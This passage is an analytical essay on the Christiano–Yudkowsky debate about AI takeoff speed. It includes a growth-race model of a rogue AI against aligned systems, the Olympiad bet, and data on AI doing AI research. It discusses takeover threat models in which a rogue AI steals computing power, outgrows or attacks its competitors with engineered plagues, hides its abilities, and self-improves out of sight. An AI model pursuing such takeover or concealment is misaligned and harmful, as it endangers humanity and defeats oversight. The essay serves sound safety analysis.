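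Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people's inventions building on one another over decades or longer. Christiano expects something much faster. In a 2018 essay, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he gives as the ordinary rate.

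During those four years, aligned systems would take the jobs, repair the software and equip the armies. If takeoff is too fast for that period to occur, a rogue AI would appear in an economy much like today's, with most of the free energy still available.

### Whether weaker systems come first

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff rests largely on incentives. If somebody could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could probably have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for those six months. Those profits are free energy, so whoever trains the weaker AI to earn them leaves less for the stronger one.

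In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano adds that AI systems are unlikely to hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to cause trouble. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training weeds out any system that holds back.

Yudkowsky answered the 2018 essay in September 2021, first in a running commentary and then in conversation with Christiano. He argues that a powerful AI's predecessors need not come much earlier or have much effect, though he doesn't deny that every powerful AI will have them. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did.

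Christiano says that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but he thinks it might come only a month before, or an hour, because self-improving AI could behave like a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction shrinks to about a 22,000th of its size after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, it grows about 22,000-fold. Similarly, an AI would soon stall if each improvement led to a slightly smaller one, but a very slightly better AI would take off.

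Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump is human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every AI as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to the design produced a much more general mind, so such jumps are possible. But the example gives little idea of how probable a jump is when thousands of engineers are looking for every profitable intermediate step.

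His point about deployment is stronger. By his account, people can already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He therefore expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. In that world, regulation and caution might keep capable aligned systems from most opportunities for years, while a rogue AI would ignore those limits. Christiano expects delays to shrink as AI improves, with a middle period of moderate delays. Premise 2, wide deployment, depends on that period lasting long enough.

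Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer on speed than their labels suggest. Christiano allows that the transformation might take only months, and that people would almost certainly lose control to incredibly powerful unaligned AI. He agrees that there will probably be no strong technical hurdle around human level, and he thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority within a few years. He finds Yudkowsky's hard thresholds much less plausible than Yudkowsky's claims about speed. He is right to care more about thresholds when arguing that aligned AI can consume the free energy, because rapid progress weakens that argument far less if everybody is progressing rapidly.

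### A race between growth rates

A simple model, offered as an illustration and not taken from Christiano, makes this easier to see. Suppose a rogue AI holds a share s of the world's capacity, meaning its combined ability to get things done. The rogue's capacity doubles r times a year and everyone else's doubles w times. After t years the rogue has s × 2^(rt) and the rest of the world has (1 − s) × 2^(wt). The two are equal when

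t = log₂(1/s − 1) / (r − w).

If the rest of the world doubles once a year (w = 1), the rogue reaches parity after these times:

| Rogue's doublings a year (r) | Starting with 0.1% of capacity | Starting with a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100 years | 200 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 12 | 11 months | 22 months |

A rogue that starts a thousand times smaller needs only twice as long, but one that doubles 2 times a year instead of 12 needs 11 times as long. This favours Christiano's emphasis on opportunities for growth, since consuming free energy means lowering r − w, the gap between the rogue's growth rate and everyone else's. Aligned systems lower r when they compete for the rogue's customers or secure the computers it would have stolen, and they raise w when they make everyone else more productive. If they raised w from 1 doubling a year to 6, a rogue that started with 0.1%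 and doubled every month would need 20 months.

In this model, a fast takeoff doesn't by itself give the rogue an advantage. If the rogue doubles 52 times a year and everyone else doubles 51 times, it still needs ten years to catch up. But speed makes a head start much more valuable. Suppose the best aligned systems are three months behind the rogue, and AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of each computer, doubles once a year. The rogue's software is then about 1.2 times as good as theirs. If software doubles every month, the rogue's is eight times as good, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. At the weekly rate, a rogue with 0.1% of the world's computers has more capacity than everyone else combined. Christiano's argument therefore requires the "slightly-less-impressive" predecessors to be close to the rogue in ability, and a three-month lag leaves them close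 only if progress is fairly slow.

The model treats growth rates as fixed, although a rogue might speed up as it improves itself or slow down as people cut off its supplies. It leaves out theft, which would shrink the rest of the world's capacity as the rogue's grew. A coup might also succeed with far less than half of the world's capacity. Most importantly, the model leaves out attacks such as engineered plagues, which a rogue could use to destroy its competitors without outgrowing them.

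### Small steps in a hard takeoff

Eli Tyre, a commenter on the dispute, objected in August 2022 that small steps may not add up to safety in a hard (very fast and abrupt) takeoff. The model shows how this could happen. Suppose ten separate measures each cut a rogue's growth rate by 10%, together reducing it to about 35% of its original level. A rogue that starts with 0.1% and doubles 12 times a year would now need a little over three years to reach parity instead of 11 months, which gives governments two extra years to find it and shut it down. If it doubles ten times a week, the same measures delay parity from about 7 days to 20, and few governments could do much with the extra 13 days.

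In March 2023, Tyre added that a system might compound its abilities faster than innovations spread through the rest of the world. In the model, r would rise but w would not. The commenter ESRogs replied that growth depends on trade. This is a good answer for physical growth, because a rogue that wants more chips must buy them from companies that depend on hundreds of suppliers, and its payments help them grow too. Anyone it trades with could also notice it. But an AI that rewrites its own software on computers it already controls doesn't need to trade with anyone, at least for a while, and this is the kind of growth Yudkowsky fears most.

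Christiano replied that modest delays and cheaper alignment don't require a pivotal act. A delay gives researchers longer to learn how to align the next generation of AI. Cheaper alignment matters because a developer that would refuse to double its costs for safety might accept a 5% increase, and each developer that accepts makes a rogue AI less likely. This is a persuasive defence of gradual risk reduction, but neither measure does much about a rogue AI that already exists and is improving every day.

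Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, published a critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky in December 2023. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated its own case in *The Problem*, and critics objected that it relies on a fast takeoff. If they are right, it will persuade few people who expect a slow one. But a slower takeoff only gives people time to consume free energy, and Christiano himself doubts that humanity will use its time well.

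### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed about that later events would settle. Yudkowsky doubted that the world economy would double in any four-year period before the world ended, and this is close to the central question in their dispute. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, so the bet would pay out only just before the world ended.

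Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. Christiano wrote in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady growth of models.

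In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google both reached the gold-medal standard. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that both scored 35 out of 42, solving the same five problems and failing the sixth. A reader later reported on the bet's page that Christiano had confirmed Yudkowsky's win.

Yudkowsky gained one "bit" of credit from the win because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano also thought it reasonable for people to change their minds very little, since neither man had studied the question carefully. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so a surprise there was weak evidence about crowded and profitable fields. He had also said that a gold medal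 won without solving the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but by less.

According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques and had not built its model specially for the Olympiad. This is mildly worrying for Christiano's argument, because a general method that suddenly works in one field may soon work in others. But two rival companies reached gold within days of each other, using somewhat different approaches, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes several companies quietly testing new models on the problems. Yudkowsky was less surprised than Christiano by how soon the result came, but Christiano's argument depends on companies being close competitors, as they were here.

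### AI that does AI research

AI research is a better test, since a rogue AI would have to do it to improve itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

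This unevenness fits Christiano's view that AI will get better at improving itself gradually, without crossing a single threshold, but it doesn't rule out a sudden acceleration later. Suppose AI does some fraction of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Automation could therefore rise steadily and still produce most of the acceleration at the end, when the last human bottlenecks disappear. Real research would speed up less, because experiments take time and computers however clever the researcher is. OpenAI's 46% is also a share of the tasks that people chose to hand over, not of all research.

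The cost of this work gives some support to premise 4. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000. To match the AI use of a thousand median researchers, a rogue AI would need about $2.4 million of computing a day at those prices. It would have to earn or steal that, and aligned systems could make both harder.

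In disagreement 7, Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly accelerate alignment research. Premise 1 depends on this claim. One reason to doubt it is that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, as Christiano acknowledges in his list of agreements. They therefore have a stronger incentive to use AI to make the next model more capable than to make it safe.

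Even if somebody has an aligned system as capable as the rogue AI, the people defending banks and hospitals may not have it. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, it said in a statement quoted by Willison that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that prototypes would be much more advanced than anything on sale.

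A rogue might well begin as one of these prototypes. The systems closest to it in capability would then be other copies of the same model, which had the same training and might share its aims. The best systems people had reason to trust would probably be older and weaker, and the faster AI was improving, the wider this gap would be. Giving defenders early access to the new model would narrow the gap only if that model was aligned.

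Slower AI progress would also narrow the gap between a rogue AI and the defenders' systems. If software doubled in quality every year instead of every month, defenders who stayed three months behind would face a rogue 1.2 times as good as their own systems instead of eight times. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies in September 2026 to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.
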